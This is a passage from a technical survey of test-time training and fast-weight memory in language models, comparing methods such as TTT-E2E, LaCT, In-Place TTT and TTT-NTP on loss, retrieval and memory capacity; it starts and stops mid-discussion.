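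### Lower loss before the first update

Tandon and colleagues plotted the loss at each position and found that most of TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention came from early tokens, with little left near the end of the context. The advantage was already there in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model had taken any test-time gradient steps.

During the first chunk, the fast weights still have their learned starting value and contain nothing from the current text, so this chunk tests the slow weights alone, like the tests of MemDLM and FocuSFT without their adapters. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, object that the comparison with full attention is uneven, because the changed MLPs of the 3-billion-parameter model increase the memory it holds for each 8,000-token text by about 50%. The extra memory could help with later chunks, but it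 can't explain an advantage in the first.

Tandon and colleagues' explanation is that TTT-E2E's starting weights have to suit only the current chunk, while full attention must use the same weights at every position.

The further the updates can move the starting weights, the freer those weights are to specialise. Only the adaptable MLPs change, and they make up about 12 per cent of the 760-million-parameter model. They also don't move far. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, trained their own 125-million-parameter TTT-E2E model and had it learn from 128 chunks of human-written text. The fast weights ended up only 1.8 per cent away from their starting value, relative to their overall size, so the model predicted the last chunk with almost the same weights as the first. This makes the explanation less plausible but doesn't refute it, because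 small changes can have large effects. In another of Luo and colleagues' experiments, a change half that size ruined the model's predictions.

The advantage might have other causes. An outer loop with exact gradients also favours weights for which different chunks of a document have similar gradients, and this could improve the slow weights at every position. The training also took more compute for the same number of tokens. The full-attention models used a different setting for encoding positions after their training on long texts, which may have slightly reduced their accuracy at the start. Careless tuning of the baseline is unlikely, since Tandon and colleagues tuned the second-stage learning rate on full attention and then used the same rate for their own method.

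An experimenter could test the explanation by training an ordinary transformer with extra weight on the loss for the first 1,000 tokens. If its early predictions became as good as TTT-E2E's while its later ones got worse, this would show that its early predictions had been worse because it was trained to predict well at every position.

Lee and colleagues redrew the curves for the first 8,000 tokens and found that the gap stayed roughly constant, even though the model updates itself every 1,000 tokens. The updates may do nothing, or the slow weights may depend on them to keep their lead, in which case removing the updates would close the gap. Luo and colleagues measured the effect directly in their 125-million-parameter model. On eleven books, the updates lowered the average loss by 0.034 compared with making none. In a separate set of tests on human-written text, the benefit was 0.085.

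The early advantage can't come from memorising the context, since the fast weights have not yet trained on any of it. The advantage also counts against the strongest version of the offloading argument. At the start of a text there is little context to use, so predictions depend mostly on knowledge stored in the slow weights. If training with an inner loop had moved useful knowledge out of the slow weights, the loss at the start should have risen, but it fell.

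Tandon and colleagues measured the loss on books outside the training set. This result doesn't show how much training text the slow weights have stored, because a model can get better at predicting new books while storing more, less, or the same amount of its training text word for word.

Luo and colleagues found a sign that TTT-E2E's slow weights store some texts closely. Before choosing books for their tests, they compared how well different models predicted the first chunk of each book, with no updates. For most books, the loss of their 125-million-parameter model was around 1.3 times that of the 3-billion-parameter model released by Tandon and colleagues. For one book it was more than ten times as high, and for another about four times. The larger model evidently predicted these two books unusually well. Luo and colleagues note that this can't prove the books were in its training data,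 and they excluded both from their main comparisons. If the books were in the training data, using an inner loop in training did not prevent the slow weights from memorising them. We can't tell whether it reduced the memorisation without an ordinary model of the same size and training to compare against.

Lee and colleagues' method, called sleep, takes no gradient steps at test time. After every 256 tokens, the model processes those tokens one or more extra times and revises the keys and values it has stored for them. The outer loss counts only the first prediction of each token, so the extra passes can help only with later text. On new computer code, an ordinary model needed 2.1 times as much context to reach the same loss as a 1.2-billion-parameter model with one extra pass, and 2.4 times as much to match one with three.

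Within the first 256 tokens, before any sleep, these models predicted code slightly worse than the ordinary model. On six short tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which end before the first sleep, the ordinary model averaged 58.95 per cent and the model with three extra passes 58.55. After three times as much training, the averages were 62.31 and 61.25. Lee and colleagues conclude that training with sleep produces a model that relies less on memorised knowledge. This training may have traded some of the knowledge in the slow weights for faster adaptation. But the differences are small, and the researchers tuned the learning rates only for the ordinary model, so the sleep models may just have trained a little less well.

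### Learning from its own output

TTT-E2E trains a model to update on text that people wrote. When the model writes a long answer, it updates on its own words instead, so training and test conditions differ, as they do in dynamic evaluation, though in a different way. Tandon and colleagues tested this by giving the model 8,000 tokens from a book and having it write the next 8,000. Qwen3-8B, a separate language model, assigned the result a higher probability than it assigned a continuation from full attention, and the samples the researchers read looked reasonable.

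Luo and colleagues continued for 128,000 tokens. They paused at intervals to measure the loss on passages from the same book, then restored the model's state so that the test couldn't affect what followed. A control copy of the model also wrote and read its own text but discarded each update. By the end, keeping the updates had raised the loss on the real passages by 3.01 in the 125-million-parameter model, 6.00 in the 760-million-parameter model and 0.40 in the 3-billion-parameter model. A rise of 3.01 multiplies perplexity by about twenty. The two copies were still close within the first 8,000 generated tokens, the length that Tandon and colleagues had tested.

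The harm comes from a feedback loop, in which each update changes the text that the next update learns from. Machine-written text did little damage in itself. When a frozen copy of the model wrote the text and another copy learned from it, over 98 per cent of the harm disappeared in both of the smaller models. With the loop in place, the 125-million-parameter model was repeating itself almost constantly after 128,000 tokens. When a fresh copy of the model was given a saved recording of such text, it became much worse if it kept the updates than if it only read the text.

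The feedback loop can occur without an outer loop in training. Luo and colleagues also used the Adam optimiser to update Qwen3-4B, a model trained in the ordinary way. At one learning rate, training the model on its own text raised its loss on real text by 1.23, whereas training it on real text lowered that loss by 0.17.

Resetting the fast weights every eight chunks removed 94 per cent of the harm in the smallest model, but on human-written text it kept only 44 per cent of the benefit of adapting. Another method tests each update on a separate passage of real text and keeps it only if the loss on that passage doesn't rise. This almost eliminated the harm while preserving useful learning from human-written text, but it requires text that the model did not write, which may not be available in the middle of a long answer.

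### Training models to adapt in 2026

Training from scratch with an inner loop takes a lot of compute, so much of the work in 2026 starts from already trained models. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adds fast weights to released models and trains them on a signal from the model's own internal state at the next token. This improved Llama-3.1-8B by 5.6 points and Mistral-7B by 3.7 on LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents. The choice of signal follows a criticism in *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) that fast weights trained by key-value binding can store information without necessarily helping predict the next token. Tandon and colleagues had found the same in a direct comparison, where replacing key-value binding with the next-token loss lowered the loss from 2.819 to 2.806.

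*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) uses the two loops to combine several attempts at a problem. Its method, TTT-Consolidate, starts with a question and eight short solutions by other language models, many or all of them wrong. The inner loop trains a LoRA adapter to predict these solutions from the question. The model then receives only the question and writes its own solution with the adapted weights. During training, the outer loop compares that solution with one from a much stronger model and changes the adapter's starting value, using gradients that run back through the inner steps. The rest of the model stays frozen.

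With Qwen3-1.7B and eight wrong solutions to every problem, TTT-Consolidate averaged 23.6 per cent over ten sets of mathematics and science questions. The same model averaged 13.0 per cent when it read the eight solutions in its prompt and could reason at length before answering. It scored higher than both, at 28.5 per cent, when it reasoned for up to 16,000 tokens without using the solutions. When up to three of the eight solutions were right, TTT-Consolidate scored 35.4 per cent, more than the model scored by reasoning without them.

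Wu and colleagues also removed each loop in turn. These are the results for the same model with eight wrong solutions, in per cent, on two sets of competition problems (AIME and HMMT) and one of research mathematics (ArXivMath):

| Training | Update at test time | AIME 2026 | ArXivMath | HMMT 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the stronger model's solutions, no inner loop | No | 3.3 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| None | Yes | 5.0 | 10.8 | 3.8 |
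| Both loops | No | 16.7 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Both loops | Yes | 26.7 | 23.6 | 18.2 |

On ArXivMath and HMMT, most of the final score depends on running the inner loop at test time with weights the outer loop has prepared for it. AIME is an exception, because the prepared weights reach 16.7 per cent there with no update. The AIME and HMMT sets have only 30 and 33 problems, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the full method did best on all three benchmarks.

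Further controls show that the gain from the updates depends on the content of the solutions. In one comparison, the full method averaged 22.0 per cent and the prepared weights without an update scored 7.5 per cent. Training the adapter on eight copies of the question lowered the score from 7.5 to 5.4 per cent, and training it on solutions to other problems lowered it to 4.0. Training a separate adapter on each solution and voting on the eight answers gave 11.7 per cent. The benefit therefore comes largely from combining information about the same problem in one set of fast weights.

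In MemDLM, by contrast, almost all the gain remained when the inner loop was off at test time. Its prompt still contained the whole text, so attention could supply whatever the fast weights did not. TTT-Consolidate leaves the eight solutions out of the final prompt, so they can influence the answer only through the fast weights. The toy transformer without attention also relies on fast weights alone, as does TTT-E2E for anything outside its window. Test-time updates seem to matter most when the model has no other access to the information.

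TTT-Consolidate uses gradient steps on the next-token loss as its inner loop on mathematical problems. It achieved little without an outer loop but did much better with one. This also qualifies a suggestion by Lee and colleagues that a fixed inner loop of this kind may be too rigid for learning from a few examples. They cite Eyuboglu and colleagues (2026), who found that the same loss improved memorisation more than mathematical reasoning, which is consistent with TTT-Consolidate's weak results without an outer loop.

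### Adapting without an outer loop

Test-time training can also succeed without an outer loop. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Akyürek and colleagues used it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few worked examples and apply it to a new case. As Tandon and colleagues describe it, the system makes altered copies of the worked examples and fine-tunes the model on them before the model attempts the new case. Akyürek and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on similar tasks, but that training was not an outer loop because it did not include the test-time updates.

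This may work partly because the inner loop trains on worked examples that come with correct answers and have the same form as the question, so reducing the loss on them trains the model to do the task. The inner loop of TTT-Consolidate instead trains on solutions that may all be wrong. Reducing the loss on those makes the model better at imitating them, and only the outer loop favours updates that lead to a correct solution.

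Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs*, show how much the choice of text matters when a model has had no preparation. Before Qwen3-4B answered each question from LongBench-v2, they trained it for 16 gradient steps on passages from the document, and they kept the whole document in the prompt. With randomly chosen passages, accuracy fell from 40.4 to 38.9 per cent. With passages of similar length chosen by GPT-5.5, which was given the correct answer, it rose to 45.9 per cent. Part of that gain may come from the selection itself, because it points the model to where the answer is.

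In Zhu and colleagues' practical version, the model chooses the passages that seem relevant to the question. This raised accuracy from 46.7 to 47.7 per cent for documents under 64,000 tokens, and from 30.7 to 35.3 per cent for documents of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Random passages raised accuracy on the longer documents to 34.2 per cent, so most of that gain didn't depend on good selection, but they lowered accuracy on the shorter documents to 43.6 per cent. Zhu and colleagues did not train a model with an outer loop on random passages, which would show whether preparation can make up for a poor choice of text.

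## Do the fast weights memorise the context?

Fast weights can improve predictions without storing specific facts from the text. Saka's gradient steps, for example, lowered the loss on long documents but didn't help the model find facts in them. In key-value binding, storage is the explicit aim of the inner loop. Each layer trains a small network to produce a token's value vector from its key vector, so that a later token can retrieve the value. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that this network doesn't work as a memory of the context, although many researchers treat it as one. They point out that models do just as well when the inner loop pushes the network away from its target values.

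### Writing a value and reading it back

Sun and colleagues set out the method in their 2024 paper on TTT layers, which take the place of attention layers. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a key k, a value v and a query q. The fast weights W belong to a small network f, which can be a single matrix (TTT-Linear) or a two-layer MLP (TTT-MLP). The layer then does two things with each token:

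- Write: take a gradient step on the binding loss |f(k; W) − v|², changing only W.
- Read: output f(q; W), using the new W.

The outer loop trains the three matrices on next-token prediction, and those matrices determine what each write stores.

If f is a single matrix and the loss has a factor of one half, the write is

W ← W + η (v − Wk) kᵀ

Suppose W starts at zero, η is 1, and the bridge report gives a key of (1, 0) for "engineer, north pier" and a value of (3, 1) for the engineer's name. The write changes the rows of W to (3, 0) and (1, 0). A later query of (1, 0) reads out the stored value, (3, 1). A similar query, (0.8, 0.6), reads out a weaker copy, (2.4, 0.8). An unrelated query, (0, 1), reads out (0, 0).

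This version is the same as DeltaNet, a recurrent design from 2021. *DeltaNet-PC* (2026) traces its write to Widrow and Hoff's 1960 learning rule. Because the write depends on the error v − Wk, it replaces old values. If the report later corrects the name to one with the value (1, 1), the error is (−2, 0), and the same query reads out (1, 1) after the write.

*Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that linear attention comes from a simpler loss, −(Wk)·v. The gradient of this loss doesn't depend on W, so each write just adds vkᵀ. After the correction, the query would return (4, 2), the sum of both names. Softmax attention belongs to the same family, and *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) treats all three as ways of fitting a function from keys to values.

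### The case for storage

Sun and colleagues see the fast weights as a compressed record of the context. The fast weights mainly keep the inputs that the small network predicts badly, because those inputs produce large gradients.

Their measurements fit this account. In a 125-million-parameter model, each write lowered the binding loss on the current token. The loss also fell further below its starting level as the layer processed more of the text, though it never reached zero. In larger models, predictions kept improving up to 32,000 tokens of context, while predictions from Mamba, a popular recurrent design, stopped improving after 16,000.

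In *Titans*, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) design the module solely for storage. They use the gradient to measure surprise, and add momentum so that the tokens after a surprising one also affect the weights. A decay term removes old content. They contrast this storage with memorising training data, which can harm privacy and generalisation. Their module learns how to memorise during training and stores the details only at test time, which they expect to reduce overfitting. With this module, their models could find a hidden fact in texts of over two million tokens.

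*Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaCT, whose inner loop aims to encode the store of keys and values as accurately as possible. Its large chunks make bigger fast weights practical, so they can reach 40 per cent of the size of the model's parameters, compared with 0.1 to 5 per cent in earlier methods. Larger fast weights gave lower loss at the end of long texts, as one would expect if they were storing the text and running short of capacity.

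### Reversing the inner loop

Liu and colleagues found that running more inner steps at test time lowered trained models' inner loss but worsened their results, both in language modelling and in view synthesis, where a model draws a scene from a new camera position. If the fast weights were a memory, fitting the keys and values better should have improved the results.

They then trained models from scratch with gradient ascent in the inner loop, so that every write raised the binding loss. In another test, they read from the fast weights with the key instead of the query. They used a LaCT language model with 760 million parameters, a smaller LaCT model for view synthesis, and ViTTT, an image classifier. View synthesis scores are in decibels and measure how closely the generated image matches the real one.

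| Inner loop | Language (perplexity, lower is better) | View synthesis (dB) | Image classification (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |

The ascent result is possible even if the fast weights memorise the context, because LaCT and ViTTT both use the dot-product loss. With this loss, ascent with the value (3, 1) makes the same change to the fast weights as descent with (−3, −1). If the outer loop learns to produce values with the opposite sign, the ascent model stores the same content as the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues also give this explanation, but they take it as evidence against memorisation, and their NVIDIA project page describes the result as "impossible under a memorization interpretation". LaCT's language model shares its value vectors with its window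 attention, so the sign change may have to happen in other slow weights there.

Ascent on the squared error would be a harder test. Suppose one fast weight starts at 0, its target is 3, and the inner rate is 1. One ascent step moves the weight to −3, which doubles the error, and the next moves it to −9. If the target is changed to −3, the weight still moves away from it, first to 3 and then to 9. If a TTT-Linear model or DeltaNet trained this way still worked, that would be much stronger evidence against the storage account.

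The dot-product loss also weakens the evidence from the experiment with extra steps. In the example of the engineer's name, reading out the correct value, (3, 1), gives a loss of −10, but reading out (6, 2) gives −20. A lower loss can therefore mean a less accurate memory. LaCT rescales its weights after each write, which limits how large the output can grow but doesn't make it match the value.

The extra steps were also added only at test time. Liu and colleagues attribute the harm to this mismatch with training, which would disrupt a memory as much as any other mechanism. *GradMem* (2026) reports that extra steps helped a different design, which writes a text into eight memory vectors by gradient descent on a reconstruction loss. On a test of recalling key-value pairs, this design did about as well as TTT-Linear with one write step. With more steps, it did better overall than both TTT-Linear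 and LaCT, though its memory held 1,024 numbers, compared with about 17,000 for TTT-Linear and 49,000 for LaCT.

Reading with the key doesn't rule out retrieval either. When "north pier" appears again on page 40, its key probably resembles the one from page 3, so it can retrieve the value stored with that earlier key. Tandon and colleagues made a similar change in their LaCT-style model, and also read before the write instead of after it. The loss hardly changed, going from 2.818 to 2.819. They suggest that reading after the write can be unnecessary when window attention supplies enough local context, and they cite earlier work for the view that keys and queries needn't be separate.

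Liu and colleagues' last piece of evidence is a plot from the view-synthesis model in which queries and keys occupy clearly different regions. They argue that a network trained on keys can't give reliable outputs for such unfamiliar queries. This doesn't follow for a single matrix. If each query were a key plus a large component at right angles to all the keys, the queries would be far from the keys, but the stored pairs would contribute the same output for each query as for its key. The argument is stronger for an MLP, which can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

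### Rewriting the layer as linear attention

Liu and colleagues also prove that a broad class of these layers can be written in the form of linear attention. Suppose the small network ends in a matrix W with no bias, and φ(x) stands for everything the network computes before that matrix. As with Clark and colleagues' Fast Weight Layers, the gradient for W is the product of the matrix's input and the error signal at its output. One gradient step on a key k(i) therefore adds φ(k(i))ᵀ g(i) to W, where g(i) is the downhill direction at the output times the learning rate. After all the writes up to token t, the read gives

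o(t) = φ(q(t)) [W(0) + φ(k(0))ᵀ g(0) + … + φ(k(t))ᵀ g(t)]

This is linear attention with transformed queries and keys, and g(i) as the values. Momentum changes only the values, weighting each by how long its gradient keeps influencing the updates. The proof assumes one gradient step per token and a linear final layer with no bias. Liu and colleagues separately derive a similar form for ViTTT, which has no such final layer.

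The result is more complicated than ordinary linear attention. If the inner loop also updates the earlier layers of the small network, φ changes with each write, so the start of a text affects how the layer transforms later keys and queries. With the squared error, g(i) also depends on what is already stored in W.

The derivation has a further gap for LaCT, which uses Muon, an optimiser that gives all directions in a gradient matrix roughly equal strength. Liu and colleagues apply this operation to each token's contribution and then add the results, whereas LaCT adds the contributions first and then applies the operation. Two identical contributions would therefore count twice in Liu and colleagues' derivation but only once in LaCT.

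To find out how much the extra machinery matters, Liu and colleagues removed it one piece at a time and retrained the model. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it:

| LaCT language model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Full version | 16.43 |
| Update only the last layer of the small network | 15.93 |
| No weight normalisation | 16.31 |
| Single matrix instead of an MLP | 16.23 |
| Same step size for every token | 16.12 |
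| No momentum | 15.97 |
| No Muon (ordinary linear attention) | 16.80 |

Most of the changes helped or made little difference, and the simplest version of the layer ran 29 times faster than the original. This is good evidence that the small network doesn't need to be deep for language modelling. But perplexity is a poor test of whether a layer stores details. In *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training*, E²-TTT was about as good as earlier methods at language modelling but far better at finding a passkey in texts eight times longer than those it trained on.

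Linear attention is itself a form of memory. Its matrix is a sum of past keys and values, and the worked example above retrieves a name from such a matrix. Behrouz and colleagues also describe linear attention as writing keys and values into a memory. The theorem therefore changes how we describe the way fast weights store the context, but it doesn't show that they store nothing. It does count against treating the small network as a lookup table that gets better as the inner loss falls.

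### When only the fast weights can carry the information

View synthesis gives a clearer answer, because the model can get information about the particular scene only from its fast weights. In LaCT's version, attention works only within one picture. The model writes the input pictures into the fast weights, then draws a new view from the camera position alone. The ascent model scored almost as well as the ordinary one on this task, so its fast weights must also have stored information about the scene.

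Cai and colleagues used the same kind of task to test Universal Test-Time Training, in which all layers write to and read from one set of fast weights. In the routed version, each write or read uses only a few small networks, or experts, from a pool. The best model, which had trained with only eleven pictures, scored 26.55 dB after 23 pictures of an object, compared with 26.54 dB for a model with full attention.

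They also blocked individual routes from writes to reads. Removing what layer 8 had written from the reads of layer 3 lowered the score by 0.69 dB. Blocking a layer's access to its own writes never lowered it by more than 0.06 dB. The stored content clearly affects the output, but the most important reads don't involve a layer looking up its own keys and values.

In language modelling, the fast weights matter much less, because attention covers the most recent tokens. When Cai and colleagues stopped a trained model with 124 million parameters from writing to its fast weights, the loss rose by only 0.008, or less than one per cent in perplexity. Tandon and colleagues' LaCT-style model had a loss only 0.009 lower than that of a model with window attention alone. The losses of Liu and colleagues' ordinary and ascent models differ by more, about 0.015. Because fast weights reduce the loss so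 little, a language model could keep a similar perplexity even if its fast weights stored far less. The published comparison should also include a model whose fast weights never change.

Retrieval tests show more of a difference. These are RULER scores for Cai and colleagues' models with 760 million parameters, in per cent. Apart from the one with full attention, each model attends to the last 4,096 tokens:

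| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window attention only | 45.2 | 22.6 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| With separate fast weights in each layer | 47.7 | 30.1 | 16.5 | 9.9 |
| With shared fast weights | 54.2 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Full attention | 41.7 | 38.0 | 33.4 | 23.6 |

At 8,000 tokens, the fast weights added 7 to 8 points, so they seem to hold some usable details from outside the window. The benefit almost disappeared at 32,000. In the models with 124 million parameters, separate fast weights were worse on average than the window alone.

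Training also affects how useful the stored content is. Cai and colleagues trained another version in which the outer gradient couldn't pass from one layer's reads to another layer's writes, although the layers still shared their fast weights. Stopping the writes in that model raised the loss by only 0.001. Apparently, the slow weights learn to write content that is useful to other layers only through the outer loop.

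There appears to be no direct reply to Liu and colleagues as of early December 2026. Their argument does not cover end-to-end methods such as TTT-E2E, where the inner loop trains on the next-token loss. The fast weights in these methods have no key-value pairs to reproduce, so a test of binding can't show whether they hold the context.

### What should each write store?

A layer could reproduce its keys and values perfectly and still store nothing that helps predict the next word. Several groups have therefore changed the target of the write:

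| Method | What the write trains the fast weights to produce or reduce |
|---|---|
| Key-value binding | A value computed from the same token |
| In-Place TTT | A learned mix of nearby token embeddings, including later ones |
| TTT-NTP | The layer's internal state at the next token |
| TTT-E2E | No local target; the write reduces the model's next-token loss |

*In-Place Test-Time Training*, from April 2026, argues against binding with a simple example. A key word appears early in a text, followed by an answer, and when the key word appears again, the model should predict the answer. Storing the key word's own embedding in the write doesn't help, because reading it back makes the key word more likely. If the write stores the embedding of the next token instead, reading it back makes the answer more likely.

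The paper proves this under two assumptions. The first is that the embeddings of different words are almost at right angles. The second is that the model's internal state at the second appearance resembles its state at the first, and that other positions have no effect on average. For example, suppose embeddings have length 1 and overlap by at most 0.01, and the two states have an inner product of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the next-token target raises the answer's score by at least 0.5, while the reconstruction target changes it by at most 0.005.

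The proof covers a fixed target, but real binding layers learn their targets. If a lower attention layer has copied information about the previous word into the current token, the key can represent the previous word and the value the current one. Binding them would then store the same association as the next-token target. The binding loss doesn't directly reward this, so the outer loop has to learn projections that make it happen.

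In-Place TTT uses the last matrix of existing MLP layers as its fast weights, so it can start from a released model. After the same further training on about 35 billion tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 78.7 per cent on RULER at 64,000 tokens with fast weights and 74.3 per cent without them. At 4,000 tokens, the version with fast weights scored slightly lower, 96.1 against 96.6. Removing either part of the learned target made a smaller model perform worse.

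*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* followed in June with TTT-NTP, which had much less further training, between 0.1 and 2 billion tokens. Here are its average RULER scores, in per cent, beside those of In-Place TTT trained on the same data:

| Model | As released | Further training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
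| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

In-Place TTT scored below every released model, but for the three larger models, further training without fast weights also lowered the score. The data or the training settings probably caused most of the drop, and In-Place TTT may need more training than it had here.

The gains on LongBench-v2 also shrink when compared with further training alone, from 5.6 to 1.9 points for Llama and from 3.7 to 2.8 points for Mistral. The test had 215 questions, so the smaller gains are equivalent to four and six more correct answers. Llama's starting score of 25.6 per cent was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

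A better-controlled experiment on Qwen3-4B changed only the target. At 16,000 tokens, using the next token's internal state as the target gave a RULER score of 82.4 per cent, while learned mixes of five earlier tokens, five later tokens, or both gave between 68.9 and 73.3. The target matters a great deal, but the reason is less clear. If the gain came from storing information about the future, the mix of later tokens should have beaten the mix of earlier ones, but all three mixes scored about the same. The gain may come from storing a single state without blending. Using the current token's own state, unblended, would test this.

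TTT-NTP also provides evidence on whether a more accurate fit helps. During training, it uses the dot-product write, which adds up one contribution per token. At test time, it instead solves for the change to the fast weights that best maps the prompt's keys to their targets, with a penalty on large changes. If a key appears a hundred times with the value (3, 1), adding up the contributions stores (300, 100), while solving for the best fit stores something close to (3, 1). Llama's average RULER score was 59.7 per cent with the solved version and 12.6 per cent with the sum. Part of that gap may be due to the size of the summed change. Removing the penalty, which lets the fast weights fit the prompt more closely, lowered Llama's score to 56.1 but made almost no difference to Qwen3-4B. A reasonably accurate fit therefore helped, even though it differed from the write used in training, but the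 closest possible fit was not the best.

Tandon and colleagues replaced the key-value binding loss within each layer with the next-token loss, while still updating a small MLP in every layer. In a model with 760 million parameters, binding had lowered the loss by 0.008 to 0.009 compared with window attention alone, and the new method, TTT-E2E, lowered it by another 0.013. Its writes use more computation because the inner gradient has to pass through the whole network instead of staying within each layer. Neither method improved recall over window attention alone. When Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in 16,000 tokens of text, window attention found it 50 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for TTT-E2E and 43 per cent for the binding model.

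## How much can fast weights hold, and what do they overwrite?

A model's fast weights stay the same size as it reads, while attention's store of keys and values grows with every token. The 760-million-parameter models that Tandon and colleagues trained have 24 layers and vectors of 1,536 numbers. With standard attention, such a model stores a key and a value in every layer for each token, or 73,728 numbers per token. After 128,000 tokens, the store holds over nine billion numbers. The fast weights hold 88 million, about as many as the store holds after 1,200 tokens.

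The fast weights could easily hold the text itself. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, so a 128,000-token text takes about 2.2 million bits, or one bit for every 40 fast weights. The practical limits are how gradient steps write to the memory and whether the model can read the result back.

The main difficulty is that all writes are stored in the same weights. Suppose a fast-weight matrix with a single row has stored 5 under the key (1, 0) and 2 under the key (0, 1), so the row is (5, 2). The model then writes 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Reading with that key gives 4.6, so the error is 5.4, and a full correction changes the row to (8.24, 6.32). The new key now returns 10, but the first key returns 8.24 instead of 5. Writing under one key leaves the value stored under another unchanged only if the two keys are at right angles, and a space of d dimensions can hold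 at most d keys that are all at right angles to each other.

*Double-Take* (Raghavan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit in a small LaCT-type fast-weight network with 32-dimensional keys. With LaCT's usual single write per chunk, recall fell quickly as the number of stored pairs grew. Taking several smaller steps instead, without rescaling the weights afterwards, kept recall nearly perfect up to 16 pairs and at 93 per cent for 32.

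Extra capacity didn't improve recall when the key and its value were at different positions in the text. Recall stayed at 10 per cent, which is chance, because each write linked a key only to the value from the same token. Mixing neighbouring tokens before the write raised recall to 92 per cent.

### Finding a needle in a long text

A needle-in-a-haystack test hides a short, unrelated string in a long text and asks the model for it at the end. RULER has three versions with one needle. The simplest hides a passkey in repeated filler sentences, and the other two hide a number or a long random identifier in essays. According to *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), the plain version is largely easy for recent long-context models, but retrieval still gets much worse when a text contains many scattered needles.

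These are passkey scores, in per cent, for 3-billion-parameter models that Tandon and colleagues fine-tuned on texts of 128,000 tokens. Every model except the one with full attention throughout uses a window of 8,000 tokens:

| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Full attention in one layer of six | 100 | 93 | 88 | 69 | 21 |
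| Window attention only | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| Gated DeltaNet and window | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| TTT-E2E | 100 | 46 | 24 | 13 | 6 |
| *Share of the text inside the window* | *100* | *50* | *25* | *12.5* | *6.3* |

TTT-E2E's scores closely match the last row. It finds the passkey about as often as the passkey lies within the window, so its fast weights seem to add nothing. The results are similar on the other two tests at 128,000 tokens, where TTT-E2E scores 5 per cent on numbers, against 86 for full attention, and 3 per cent on identifiers, against 64.

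Yet the same model predicts books slightly better than full attention does. Both results are possible because language-modelling loss is an average over all tokens, and few tokens depend on an exact string from far back. Suppose a book of 128,000 tokens has 100 that the model could predict only by recalling such a string, and each failure adds 10 to that token's loss. The average rises by less than 0.008. Adapting to the book's subject and style can easily outweigh that by improving every prediction a little.

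Tandon and colleagues accept this trade-off. They aim to compress the context, which means leaving out details that seem irrelevant, and a needle is irrelevant by design. The outer loop probably reinforces this. Web pages and books rarely repeat a random string thousands of tokens later, so slow weights that made such strings retrievable would hardly lower the training loss.

Saka found a similar failure in models without an outer loop. The fast weights were updated by gradient steps on a whole document, and the model then answered with only the last 2,000 tokens in view. The updates changed the score on every task by at most two points. An apparent gain of 5 points on 60 LongBench-v2 questions shrank to 1.3 points on 149. In another test, the model recalled 80 per cent of new facts when they were in its prompt and 30 per cent after learning them through gradient steps.

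*SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026) withdrew an earlier report that adding a small exact store for surprising tokens fixed this problem. The method judged surprise by the fast weights' reconstruction error, but early in a text everything has a high error, so needles didn't stand out. The store kept at most 1 per cent of needles placed a tenth of the way into the text. Even when the experimenter put the needle into the store by hand, the model could barely use it. Its loss on the needle fell by about 0.06 from 2.30, the loss from guessing among ten equally likely options.

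### Does a larger memory help?

Tandon and colleagues varied the number of layers that adapt in their 24-layer model. With one or three adaptable layers, the model fell behind full attention as the context grew. With six it kept pace, and with twelve it did about as well as with six. Each layer contributes roughly 15 million fast weights, so the benefit levelled off between 44 and 88 million. Adapting more layers also lets the updates reach deeper into the network, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. They measured the loss on books, so the results don't show that more layers would improve exact recall.

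A second comparison kept the next-token loss but changed the arrangement of the fast weights. One version adapted a small MLP in every layer, with 18 million fast weights in total. The final version adapted full-size MLPs in six layers, with 88 million. The final version processed text twice as fast because gradients passed through fewer layers, but its loss was almost the same (2.805 against 2.806). Both models processed only 8,000 tokens, all within the attention window, so extra memory had little chance to help.

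### A memory with 262,144 slots

Making an MLP larger slows every read and write, because each token uses all of the MLP's weights. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) avoids this by using a large table, and each token uses only eight of its rows. The table in each memory layer has 262,144 rows, and each row is a vector of 512 numbers.

To find the right slots quickly, the layer splits a query into two halves and compares each half with a separate list of 512 keys. Each pair of keys, one from each list, identifies one of 262,144 slots (512 × 512), so the layer needs 1,024 comparisons instead of 262,144. It picks the eight best slots and outputs a weighted average of their contents.

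The inner loop trains those slots to produce the value vector of the next token. If s(i) is the weight of slot i, the write is

V(i) ← V(i) + g s(i) (v − v̂) / N(i)

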